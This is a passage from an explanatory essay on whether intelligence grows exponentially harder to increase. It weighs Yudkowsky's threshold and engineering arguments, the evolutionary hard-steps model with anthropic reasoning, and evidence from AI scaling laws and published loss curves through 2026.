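One reply is that the effects of language and culture can't be separated from those of individual intelligence. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. The objector can accept this and still hold that communication was a threshold. A species can gain the ability to accumulate knowledge only once, so improving brains further might bring much smaller gains.

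Yudkowsky answers that humans may be barely over the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly and with many errors, whereas AIs could copy whole skills exactly or run thousands of copies of their best scientist. The objector can reply that the first one percent of the way to perfect sharing might bring most of the benefit. A thousand individuals who share a little knowledge could outdo a hundred million who share none, while perfect sharing might add much less beyond that. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the printing press, which came long after speech and writing but seems to have brought even larger gains than they did. That would be odd if nearly all the benefit came from crossing the threshold.

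The formula for accumulated knowledge supports his side, at least in its simple form. Going from no copying to 90 percent multiplies the stock of knowledge by ten, as does going from 90 to 99 percent. The objector needs an extra assumption, such as that the most useful discoveries come first. Printing is only moderately good evidence, because population, trade and science were growing at the same time.

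A second proposed threshold is generality. Humans can think about the number thirty-seven and chimpanzees apparently can't, so perhaps a mind that reaches the human level can think about anything. This resembles the result in computer science that any computer that can perform a certain basic set of operations can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky finds this argument much weaker than the one about communication. A person with unlimited paper and patience could simulate a great mathematician's brain by hand and still not understand the mathematics. Some people try to learn linear algebra and fail, which suggests that humans aren't far past any such threshold. People could hardly have imagined future technologies beyond human understanding, so the fact that all the ones they have imagined seem understandable is little evidence that humans can understand everything.

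Every gain is in a sense a one-time gain, since an invention like the steam engine can only be made once. Yudkowsky accepts that human ancestors crossed some thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species has already crossed all the important ones, especially when he can name abilities that humans lack, such as adding hardware to their brains or rewriting their own mental processes. These examples show that further thresholds are possible, but not how much would be gained by crossing them. He also admits that past growth rates can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains, because a series of separate thresholds could produce the same curve as a steady return on intelligence.

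### What culture does to cost and payoff

Suppose that, on some agreed measure, people achieve 1,000 times as much as apes, and that achievement is individual ability multiplied by inherited knowledge. If ability differs by a factor of 10, knowledge accounts for the other factor of 100.

The step then looks easier for evolution. Selection had to produce only a tenfold gain in ability, including the ability to copy and talk, and generations of learners supplied the rest without further change in their genes. But the gain from individual intelligence also looks smaller. A mind that exceeded people by as much as people exceed apes would achieve 10 times as much with the same knowledge, not 1,000 times.

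The small amount of evolution between apes and humans is also less encouraging for optimists than it seems, because evolution added less intelligence in those six million years than the Moon landing suggests. Each unit of intelligence may therefore have been hard to gain. In the earlier calculation, where each level was ten times as hard to reach as the one before, humans were only 0.005 levels above apes. Culture makes a small gap easier to believe, but perhaps not one that small, since apes raised among people, with human teachers and tools, have never come close to learning algebra.

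Multiplication also favours Yudkowsky in one way, because the more a society knows, the more it gains in absolute terms from a given improvement in ability. Slightly better reasoning might help an ape crack a few more nuts, but it might help a researcher with a library and a laboratory cure a disease. So although culture reduces the share of past success that is due to individual intelligence, it can make the next improvement in intelligence more valuable.

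To find out how much individual intelligence matters, we need cases in which ability and knowledge vary separately. Over recorded history, knowledge grew while human brains changed little. People with similar schooling have more similar knowledge, yet their achievements still differ widely. Von Neumann, for example, had access to roughly the same books as his colleagues and achieved far more than most of them. Such cases suggest that more ability still helps well beyond the ordinary human level, though people also differ in luck, effort and the quality of their teachers. AI systems trained on human text allow a cleaner comparison, because developers can change the model while keeping the text the same.

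## Luck: whether the step was improbable and we see only the success

Stronger selection, larger brains and inherited knowledge could each help explain how human ancestors advanced so far in six million years, but those ancestors could also have been lucky. Suppose apes give rise to a technological species on only one in a million planets with apes. People on such a planet would still find that their ancestors had made the step, and they would have no failures to compare it with.

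This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because there is someone to look at the record only where observers evolved. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two possibilities. In one, brains can improve along a smooth path, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that it evolves on only one such planet in $10^{1000}$. Either way, every civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors. So the existence of human intelligence doesn't by itself show that it was easy to evolve, and we need other evidence, such as how long the step took.

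### Picking locks against a deadline

The time a task takes is normally a good guide to its difficulty. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* describes an ornithologist who sets crows puzzles ranging from easy to nearly impossible. If we hear only about the crows that finished before a deadline, their times are not a good guide to how hard the puzzles were.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter worked out what to expect from a record of successes. In his model, an evolutionary step is *hard* if its expected waiting time is longer than the time a planet allows. His paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) illustrates this with dice. Two sixes in a row are easy to get in hundreds of throws, but would count as a hard step if there were time for only a dozen.

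The economist Robin Hanson explains the model with locks, in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails, and we hear only about the successes. In one successful run, the times might be 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, from shortest to longest. The two shortest times probably belong to the two easy locks. The other three times are about the same, although the hardest of those locks takes, on average, a hundred times as long as the easiest. Even a lock with an average time of a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a typical successful run.

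This happens because a very hard lock is about equally unlikely to open in any given minute of the hour. Suppose evolution must complete *n* hard steps in order, and that step *i* has a constant chance $\lambda_i$ per year of happening once the previous step is complete. The probability density for waits of $t_1, \dots, t_n$ years is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t_i} \approx \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n,$$

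because each $\lambda_i t_i$ is close to zero. The waiting times have dropped out of the right-hand side, so every way of fitting the waits into the available time *T* is about equally likely. The difficulty of the steps affects how rare success is, but not when the steps happen on the planets that succeed. There, the completion times are spread like *n* random points on a line of length *T*.

The chance of success is the product above multiplied by $T^n/n!$, so it rises as the *n*th power of the time available. With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 32 times as likely to produce a civilisation. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses this power law to estimate when advanced life should appear across the universe.

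Random points leave gaps that average $T/(n+1)$, and the chance that a given gap is shorter than *x* is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{x}{T}\right)^n.$$

With five steps in five billion years, the average gap is about 830 million years. The chance that a given gap is under six million years is $1 - 0.9988^5$, or about 0.6 percent.

Yudkowsky uses a simplified version of Shulman and Bostrom's analysis to conclude that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short to plausibly contain a hard step. He says nearly the same of the fifty million years since our mouse-like ancestors, for which the formula gives 4.9 percent. The much longer gap between spiders and lizards might more plausibly contain one. On this view, Earth may have been extremely lucky to get mice, but the evolution from mice to people was about as easy as it looks.

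The model also limits the total number of hard steps, because many hard steps would usually use up nearly all the available time. Shulman and Bostrom report Hanson's result that if there were seven, and Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left, only 21 percent of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. With a hundred hard steps, the same formula gives less than one in a billion. So the growth of intelligence can't have been a long series of highly improbable accidents, each hidden by the selection effect.

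### When the wait began

Shulman and Bostrom draw a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky. They infer that *at most one* hard step has occurred since the human and chimpanzee lines split, so the step from ape to human may still have been hard. The 0.6 percent is the chance that two successive hard steps come within six million years of each other. Another hard step so soon after reaching ape level would be very unlikely if reaching ape level was itself a hard step, but if it was easy, the wait for the next hard step could have begun long before.

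The wait for human intelligence began when the first animals that could have made the step appeared, not when our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. We choose the date of the split in hindsight, and whatever makes humans different from chimpanzees had to evolve after it, however long the wait had already been. Similarly, someone who waits an hour for a bus has still waited an hour, even if they last looked at their watch a minute before it came.

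Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, so he counts the traits that separate humans from their close animal relatives as an unlikely step. Carter originally proposed two hard steps, the establishment of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" (quoted in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, 2026). Mills and colleagues surveyed eight works that propose hard steps and found the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, or something equivalent, in all of them.

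The result depends heavily on when the wait began. Suppose that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. If the step was hard, it was about equally likely to happen at any time between the start of the wait and the end of that period. The table gives the chance that a hard step would come as early as this one did, and how many times more probable the actual date is if the step was easy than if it was hard. The last column assumes the expected waiting time that best fits the date, so it shows the most that the timing could favour an easy step.

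| Start of the wait | Length of the wait | Chance that a hard step comes this early | Greatest support for an easy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor with chimpanzees | 6 million years | 0.6% | 62 to 1 |
| First large-brained dolphins | 20 million years | 2% | 19 to 1 |
| Mouse-like ancestors | 50 million years | 5% | 8 to 1 |
| Early animals, as Watson suggests | 500 million years | 33% | 1.2 to 1 |

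If only an ape could have made the step, the timing is good evidence that it was easy. Apes with similar brains probably lived before the split, though, which would lengthen the wait somewhat. If many kinds of animal could have made it, the timing is almost no evidence of how hard the step was.

There are reasons to favour the upper rows. Apes had hands, a complex social life and the compact primate brain, and few other animals had all three. Any luck evolution needed to bring these traits together counts towards reaching ape level, not towards the later step to human level.

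The table also assumes that the opportunity lasts a billion years. Suppose it lasts only 12 million, perhaps because apes soon settle into ways of life that don't lead to human-level intelligence. If a hard step happens in that time, it has an even chance of happening within the first six million years. If there is a 10 percent chance that the opportunity is this brief on *every* planet, the 0.6 percent in the first row rises to about 5.5 percent. But if it is brief on only 10 percent of planets and long on the rest, the figure barely changes, because nearly all the successes happen on planets where the opportunity is long.

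Shulman and Bostrom describe how human-level intelligence could be improbable and still evolve quickly wherever it does evolve. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly, that few kinds can be developed to human level, and that the first kind to appear takes over the niches in which others might have evolved. Each planet then gets only one chance. Most fail, but the few that succeed do so quickly, so we can't detect the luck from dates alone. Something similar could be true of apes, if the first lineage to become clever usually has the wrong kind of brain and keeps others out of its niche.

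### What other clever animals show

The selection effect hides only the difficulty of things that observers needed to exist. Shulman and Bostrom contrast these with echolocation, which humans didn't need. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 percent or 100 percent of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Intelligence has evolved several times outside the human line, which is evidence of the same kind.

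The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and humans last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to great apes in tool use and number sense. Dolphins also evolved large brains independently.

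Evolution has therefore repeated much of the path from simple nervous systems to complex learning and tool use, so the path probably didn't require extraordinary luck. But Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons for caution. First, all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and they may also have inherited some less obvious advantage. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which were already present in a common ancestor. Second, a crow's brain may solve similar problems in a way that can't be developed much further, just as a chess program can beat any human without being a step towards general intelligence.

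No other surviving lineage has made the step from ape-level to human-level intelligence. Mills and colleagues argue that the gap is smaller than it seems, because tool use, problem solving and following another animal's gaze all occur in other species. But even if human intelligence differs only in degree, as they believe, that difference could still have been hard to evolve.

The failure of other clever animals to develop technology shows that the step isn't *very* easy. Suppose four lineages spent 20 million years each at roughly ape-level intelligence, 80 million in all, and none went further. If such a lineage made the step once every 27 million years on average, there was a 95 percent chance of at least one success, so the true average is probably longer. It could be a trillion years, since we would still expect to see four failures. The only success that could count against such a long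 average is our own, and we were bound to observe that one however improbable the step was.

A step that is unlikely in any one lineage can still be likely to happen somewhere on a planet. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) recounts a debate on this point between the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Mayr thought intelligence must be improbable because only one of about 50 billion species had evolved it. Sagan replied that many individually unlikely paths can add up to a likely outcome. For example, if five lineages each make the step once every 500 million years on average, the first success takes only about 100 million years on average.

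### Did humans appear late for a reason?

Carter's case for hard steps began with the fact that humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. The Earth may become uninhabitable in another billion years as the Sun grows brighter. Carter saw no reason why evolution should normally take about as long to produce intelligent life as a planet stays habitable. If it normally took much less time, we should have appeared far earlier. He therefore concluded that it normally takes much longer, and that it succeeds on only a few planets, late in their habitable periods.

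Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned this argument into a calculation. They considered four transitions: the origins of life, of complex cells, of sexual reproduction, and of intelligence with language. For each, they let the expected waiting time range from the time a bacterium takes to divide to $10^{10}$ billion years, with every tenfold range equally likely. They then updated these probabilities on when the transitions occurred. More than 99 percent of the probability went to rates at which a planet like Earth has less than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligent life before it becomes uninhabitable.

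Much of this result comes from the starting assumptions, which already gave such rates a probability of 82 percent before the calculation included the dates. But only a large change in those assumptions would reverse it. We would have to assume that no transition takes more than about four billion years on average to get even a 50 percent probability that the rates give intelligence more than a 10 percent chance of evolving in time.

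The calculation is weak evidence about the step from ape to human, because it treats everything from sexual reproduction, 1.2 billion years ago, to human intelligence as one transition, and most of that wait was over before there were any apes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that finding life within five million years of Earth becoming habitable would be enough to conclude that the origin of life isn't extremely rare. If the wait for human intelligence began with apes, it was almost as short. Under their starting assumptions, with a six-million-year wait and another billion habitable years, the odds are about seven to one that the expected wait is under a billion years. These odds are lower than the 62 to 1 in the table because the assumptions also give a lot of weight to extremely short waits, which don't fit the date.

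Humanity's late arrival may also be weaker evidence than Carter thought. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes it as only weak evidence that intelligence evolves at a low rate, though it suggests the conclusion holds for both narrow and broad definitions of intelligence.

Mills and colleagues offer an explanation for humans' late arrival that needs no hard steps. People can't live long-term with less than roughly 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9 percent or so of Earth's history. Other conditions may have delayed earlier transitions in the same way, so that each happened fairly soon after the planet was ready. If this is right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, which Mills and colleagues propose as a test. They don't claim to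 have refuted the hard-steps model.

Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly not find planets with life and atmospheres like ours, because he thinks oxygen-producing photosynthesis was probably a hard step. He accepts that the environment caused long delays. Adding 1.5 billion years of delay to the model reduces the best estimate from four hard steps to between two and three, one of which is the arrival of humans.

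A lack of oxygen can explain why there were no apes a billion years ago, but not why no technological species appeared in most of the 400 million years after oxygen became plentiful. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which intelligence becomes possible only with vertebrates on land, 340 million years ago. This shifted probability towards faster rates, but more than 60 percent of it remained on rates at which intelligent life has less than one chance in a trillion of arising. We therefore can't tell from the late start of complex life whether the human step was hard.

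### Is our existence evidence?

So far, we have assumed that our own existence is no evidence that intelligence is common. Philosophers disagree about this, and Shulman and Bostrom compare the two main rules for reasoning from our own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours theories on which there are more observers.

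They illustrate the rules with a story about a coin. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling alone, heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1 percent of people would be after tails. Adding self-indication makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

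On one theory, half of all planets with apes produce people, and on another only one in a million do. If you treat yourself as a random member of all civilisations, your existence favours neither theory, and you have to rely on evidence from dates and other animals. If the group also includes apes, finding yourself human favours the first theory, because a larger share of the group is then human. Self-indication multiplies the odds of the first theory over the second by 500,000, which outweighs any evidence in the table of waiting times.

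But self-indication doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence, because observers like us, who live on an old planet and see no signs of aliens, might be less common if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-indication allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not so rare that most of the resources that could support observers go unused.

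The rule also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. If there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, self-indication makes that certain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that the rule would also support any bizarre theory with a large enough population. Suppose all other evidence made it a trillion trillion times as likely that human-level intelligence evolves on only one living planet in $10^{1000}$ as that it evolves on most of them. By Shulman and Bostrom's calculation, someone who follows the rule should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that its evolution isn't that hard.

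## From evolution to engineering: what AI development shows about the cost

Even if human intelligence evolved easily and without unusual luck, engineers might find it hard to build. Yudkowsky expects them to find it easier, because natural selection has no foresight and can't make half of a useful machine now and the other half later. His example is the freely turning wheel. Wheels are efficient, and one spins inside ATP synthase, the molecule that makes most of a cell's usable energy, yet they have evolved only a handful of times. Half a wheel is presumably useless to an animal. An engineer can plan the whole wheel, change several parts at once and reuse a good axle from another design.

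Yudkowsky therefore expects engineers to need less effort than evolution did to reach each level of intelligence. He also expects the last stretch to human level to be short. He says he would be astonished if researchers took eighty years to build a machine as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then needed another ninety to reach human level.

If brains evolved for 500 million years before *Homo erectus* and for 1.8 million years afterwards, the later period added less than 0.4 percent to the time already taken. The same share of eighty years is about three and a half months, so ninety years would be more than 300 times as long as the fossil record suggests.

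But one curve can lie below another and still have a different shape. Suppose evolution needs 1,000 units of effort to reach *Homo erectus* and 1,004 to reach modern humans, while engineers need 10 and 900. The engineers do better at both levels, yet their last step takes 890 units and evolution's takes 4. If $V(n)$ is evolution's total effort to reach level *n* and $E(n)$ is the engineers', a lower curve guarantees only that

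$$E(h) - E(e) \le V(h) - E(e),$$

where *e* is the level of *Homo erectus* and *h* is human level. Here the right-hand side is 994 units, which is nearly everything evolution ever spent. There is also no exchange rate between a year of selection and a year of engineering, so even the claim that one curve lies below the other is hard to state exactly.

Yudkowsky's ninety years would require something in the last step to be easy for blind search but hard for engineers. That could be the case, because evolution tests every design in thousands of bodies at once, over whole lifetimes, and engineers can't easily copy such trials. If the step to human intelligence consisted mostly of abilities that prove useful only over decades, such as judging whom to trust, engineers could be slow to reproduce them. It would still be a coincidence if the hard part fell in the last 0.4 percent of the history,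 and Yudkowsky's argument amounts to saying that we shouldn't count on it.

### Do similar brains mean a narrow human range?

Yudkowsky has also argued that the last stretch is short because all human brains are nearly identical compared with a mouse's. The distance from an ordinary person to Einstein looks large to us, but it should be tiny next to the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* describes what this could mean for AI. A machine might reach chimpanzee level in 2030, ordinary human level on January 1, 2040, and Einstein's level the next day.

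Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, thinks the inference is a mistake. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one has the same design as a fast one but has a fault, such as a broken fuel tank. An afternoon of tinkering would fix it because nearly all the design work is already done, whereas going from the first cars to a working rocket car might take two centuries. So the the small difference between slow and fast rocket cars doesn't show that someone building a car from scratch will soon match the fastest once their car moves at all. The cleverest people, likewise, may be better copies of the same design rather than better designs. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level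 of dead humans long ago without quickly reaching the level of living ones.

Genetics makes broken fuel tanks likely. Every child is born with some new harmful mutations, and selection removes them only gradually. Suppose each generation adds *U* of them per person, and each cuts its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s*. In the simplest model, the average person ends up carrying

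$$\frac{U}{s} \text{ harmful mutations, with a standard deviation of } \sqrt{U/s}.$$

If each person has one new mutation and each mutation reduces reproductive success by 1 percent, people carry 100 such mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If each one also lowers a test score by a point, the scores will have a standard deviation of 10 points. This calculation doesn't depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain. We would see clever and slow people either way, so we can learn little about that difficulty from their existence. Grace allows one exception, which is that the spread would be informative if the harm a typical mutation does were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain.

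The same reasoning distinguishes the range of human intelligence from the step from ape to human. In a reply to a reader, Grace suggests that the distance from the best chimpanzee to the best human does reflect improvements in design. If so, the width of the human range isn't evidence of how hard that step was.

Slate Star Codex accepts that mutations explain why people differ, but finds it puzzling that the difference looks large beside the gap between a mouse and a person. One explanation may be that people do tasks like chess with mental equipment that evolved for something else. The post compares this to a child whose powerful gaming computer runs only *Minecraft*, so the child has to build a calculator out of *Minecraft* blocks. Yudkowsky similarly points out that a chess champion loses to a pocket calculator at multiplication, despite having a brain that may perform $10^{16}$ operations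 a second. A bad chess player may be using almost none of that power, and so play nearly as badly as possible.

Another answer is that the human range really is enormous, because humans are so far beyond every other animal. The post tests this with the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap from chimpanzee to human is larger than the gap from mouse to chimpanzee by subtraction (5 points against 2) but smaller by ratio (three times against five), so the answer again depends on the choice of scale.

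Anyone who argues that AI progress will be slow because the human range is enormous has to explain why evolution crossed that range so quickly. AI that improves at a steady pace would take a long time to cross it, but evolution did so in a few million years, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once a brain has the right design. Slate Star Codex likens this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent and then easy to make bigger.

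### How long machines took to cross it

Apart from theory, we can look at how long machines took to go from poor human performance to the best. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collected several cases, mostly board games, and in the best-documented ones it took decades. Newer cases are much shorter:

| Task | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | rating of 1,300 | world champion, about 2,800 | about 40 years |
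| Draughts | respectable amateur, 1952 | above the second-highest-rated player, 1994 | about 40 years |
| Go | beginner | strong professional | about 25 years |
| Naming objects in photographs | less practised human, 2012 | well-practised human, 2015 | about 3 years |
| Mathematics | children aged 9 to 12, 2021 | research mathematicians, 2026 | about 5 years |

The photographs come from ImageNet, an annual contest in sorting pictures into a thousand categories. One person who had practised a good deal got 5.1 percent of them wrong, and another who had practised less got 12 percent wrong. The best program's error rate fell from around 16 percent in 2012 to under 4 percent in 2015.

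OpenAI reported in 2021 that its best system solved 55 percent of a set of school math word problems, while a small group of children solved 60 percent. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and a year later AI was producing new mathematics.

These times depend heavily on the starting point. Slate Star Codex reports that in 1997 the best Go program beat an eleven-year-old, with a large handicap in the program's favour. By September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. Reaching that level took about twenty years if measured from the 1997 game, or six months if measured from September 2015.

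Years are also a poor measure of input here, as they were for evolution. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it rose about a millionfold during the forty years that chess programs took to climb 1,500 rating points, and developers spent much of that time waiting for faster machines. Mathematics took only five years partly because developers increased their spending on training so quickly. The table therefore shows that AI spends time inside the human range, contrary to the story of the first and second of January, but not that the range is wide when measured by effort.

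### No ape stage

Nobody can say when Yudkowsky's ninety years would begin, because no machine was ever at the level of *Homo erectus*. Developers train language models on text written by modern people. The models learned about contract law and quantum mechanics without first learning to find food, balance on a branch or keep track of a rival in the troop. They excel at some tasks that, among animals, only humans can do, but they lack skills that every ape has.

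Handling objects is the clearest case of AI abilities arriving in a different order from the one in which they evolved. AI Impacts reports that, before large language models, the roboticist Aaron Dollar estimated that robots' general grasping ability had come less than one percent of the way to human level in two decades. All apes can grasp objects well, but machines mastered algebra first.

Another roboticist, Hans Moravec, had noticed the pattern by the 1980s and gave an evolutionary explanation. Seeing and moving have hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind them, while abstract reasoning is a thin, recent addition that seems hard to us only because we are new to it. On this view, if the final step to human intelligence was easy, we should expect machines to do mathematics before they can fold laundry. This pattern therefore gives some support to Yudkowsky's inference from evolution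 to engineering. It also means that AI doesn't have to pass through an "ape level", so nobody should expect a machine exactly as clever as a chimpanzee to appear first as a warning.

Yudkowsky's general expectation about speed has held up well. Historians usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and machines were proving new theorems seventy years later. Measured in years, engineers have been far faster than evolution.

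However, engineers had help that evolution didn't, because language models learn from text produced by human brains and thousands of years of cumulative culture. This text is a hidden variable, like the compact primate brain that human ancestors inherited. Without writing, engineers might have got nowhere near human level in the same seventy years. The speed of AI progress is therefore good evidence that human-level abilities are easy to copy from human records, but weaker evidence that they are easy to produce from nothing.

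Machines can also learn without copying people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. Developers now use a related method, *reinforcement learning*, in which a language model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In such fields, machines can clearly go beyond what people have recorded, but most of these machines started from a model already trained on those records.

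So the claim that engineers can do better than blind selection holds, at least when measured in years. But the assumption that they go through the same stages as evolution does not hold, and without it we can't use the fossil record to estimate how large the next step will be. Developers' actual spending is a better guide to how the cost rises.

### Prediction error and computing power

Developers can measure one part of this precisely. Most of the computing power in a language model's first stage of training, called *pretraining*, goes into predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how log-perplexity measures success at this. The model sees the start of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. We take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came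 next. The average of this value over many tokens is the log-perplexity, which developers also call the *loss*.

In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues published what they called scaling laws. Loss fell smoothly as they increased computing power, the amount of text and the number of adjustable values in the model. The programming podcast CoRecursive sums up the lesson that companies drew: throwing chips at the problem just worked. For computing power *C*, used as efficiently as possible, the 2020 estimate was

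$$L(C) = k\,C^{-0.05},$$

where *k* is a constant. A tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by only 11 percent. Halving it takes

$$2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

times as much. If we count every 10 percent fall in loss as one level, each level takes about eight times the computing power of the one before, which is exponential hardness in exactly the sense defined at the start.

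Those numbers are now out of date. They came from models far smaller than today's, and in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Hoffmann's team also added a floor to the formula, because some text is unpredictable even in principle. Nobody can know, for example, which name a novelist will choose next. By their fit, a good model of the time had a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 was floor. How hard it is to halve the loss therefore depends on whether we measure it from zero or from the floor. No amount of computing power could halve the total, but halving the part above the floor would take roughly 50 to 100 times the computing power, depending on whose fit we use, rather than a million times.

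The basic shape has lasted, though. Magic, a company that builds coding systems, trained four models, each with roughly ten times the computing power of the one before. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives their errors on text they had not seen. From the smallest model to the largest, a roughly thousandfold increase in computing power, the error fell by 21 percent on private code, 27 percent on research papers and 34 percent on mathematical reasoning. The 2020 formula gives a fall of 29 percent for a thousandfold increase. Six years of better methods had greatly reduced the error at any given level of computing power, but had not made it fall much faster as computing power increased.

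### Why a small drop in error can matter a lot

GPT-4's loss of 0.91 means that it typically assigned the correct next token a probability of $e^{-0.91}$, or 40 percent. The model that began to do original mathematics had a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to 47 percent. The loss is an average over all tokens, from closing brackets and stock phrases to the one number that completes a difficult calculation, so a model that improves only on tokens like that number barely lowers it.

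Long tasks widen the gap between error and ability further. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from simple arithmetic. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, then the number of steps it can complete half the time is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time has an even chance of completing a task of between 6 and 7 steps without a mistake. At 99 percent accuracy, the task can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9 percent, about 693. The improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent adds a tenth as much accuracy as the improvement from 90 to 99, so progress appears to slow on a chart of accuracy, but each improvement makes the manageable task about ten times longer.

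They tested this with a task that needs no planning or knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. In every turn it receives some of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Small models did the first step almost perfectly but soon became inaccurate, while larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. The formula was too optimistic in one respect, because the models' accuracy didn't stay constant. A model made more mistakes once its context contained its earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

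Longer tasks still take more computing power. When accuracy is high, *H* is close to $0.69/(1-p)$, so doubling the length of a task requires halving the rate of mistakes. If mistakes fell as slowly as the 2020 formula for loss, each doubling would take a million times the computing power. The argument works only if the mistakes that matter fall much faster than average prediction error.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, multiplying the training computing power by a fixed amount multiplied the length of task a model could complete by a roughly fixed amount, and the relationship was about the same in both families. As with chess ratings, whether this counts as exponentially hard depends on the scale. It does if we count levels in doublings of task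 length, but not if we count them in hours.

### The loss record since 2022

Until recently, outsiders could only guess whether the largest companies were still reducing their loss. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures that Pachocki published for OpenAI in November 2026. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The exact ratio is uncertain because it depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a range of four to ten.

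Some of the curve's shape could come from how it was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. Toby Ord suspects that the bend itself may be an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small. According to the post, measurement error probably doesn't explain the bend, because only a large error could change the slope so much.

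The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, though the later model could do far more. Most of the improvement in those years came after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference.

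Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. Anyone who had judged the cost of intelligence from OpenAI's loss between 2023 and 2025 would have concluded, very wrongly, that progress had become almost impossibly expensive.

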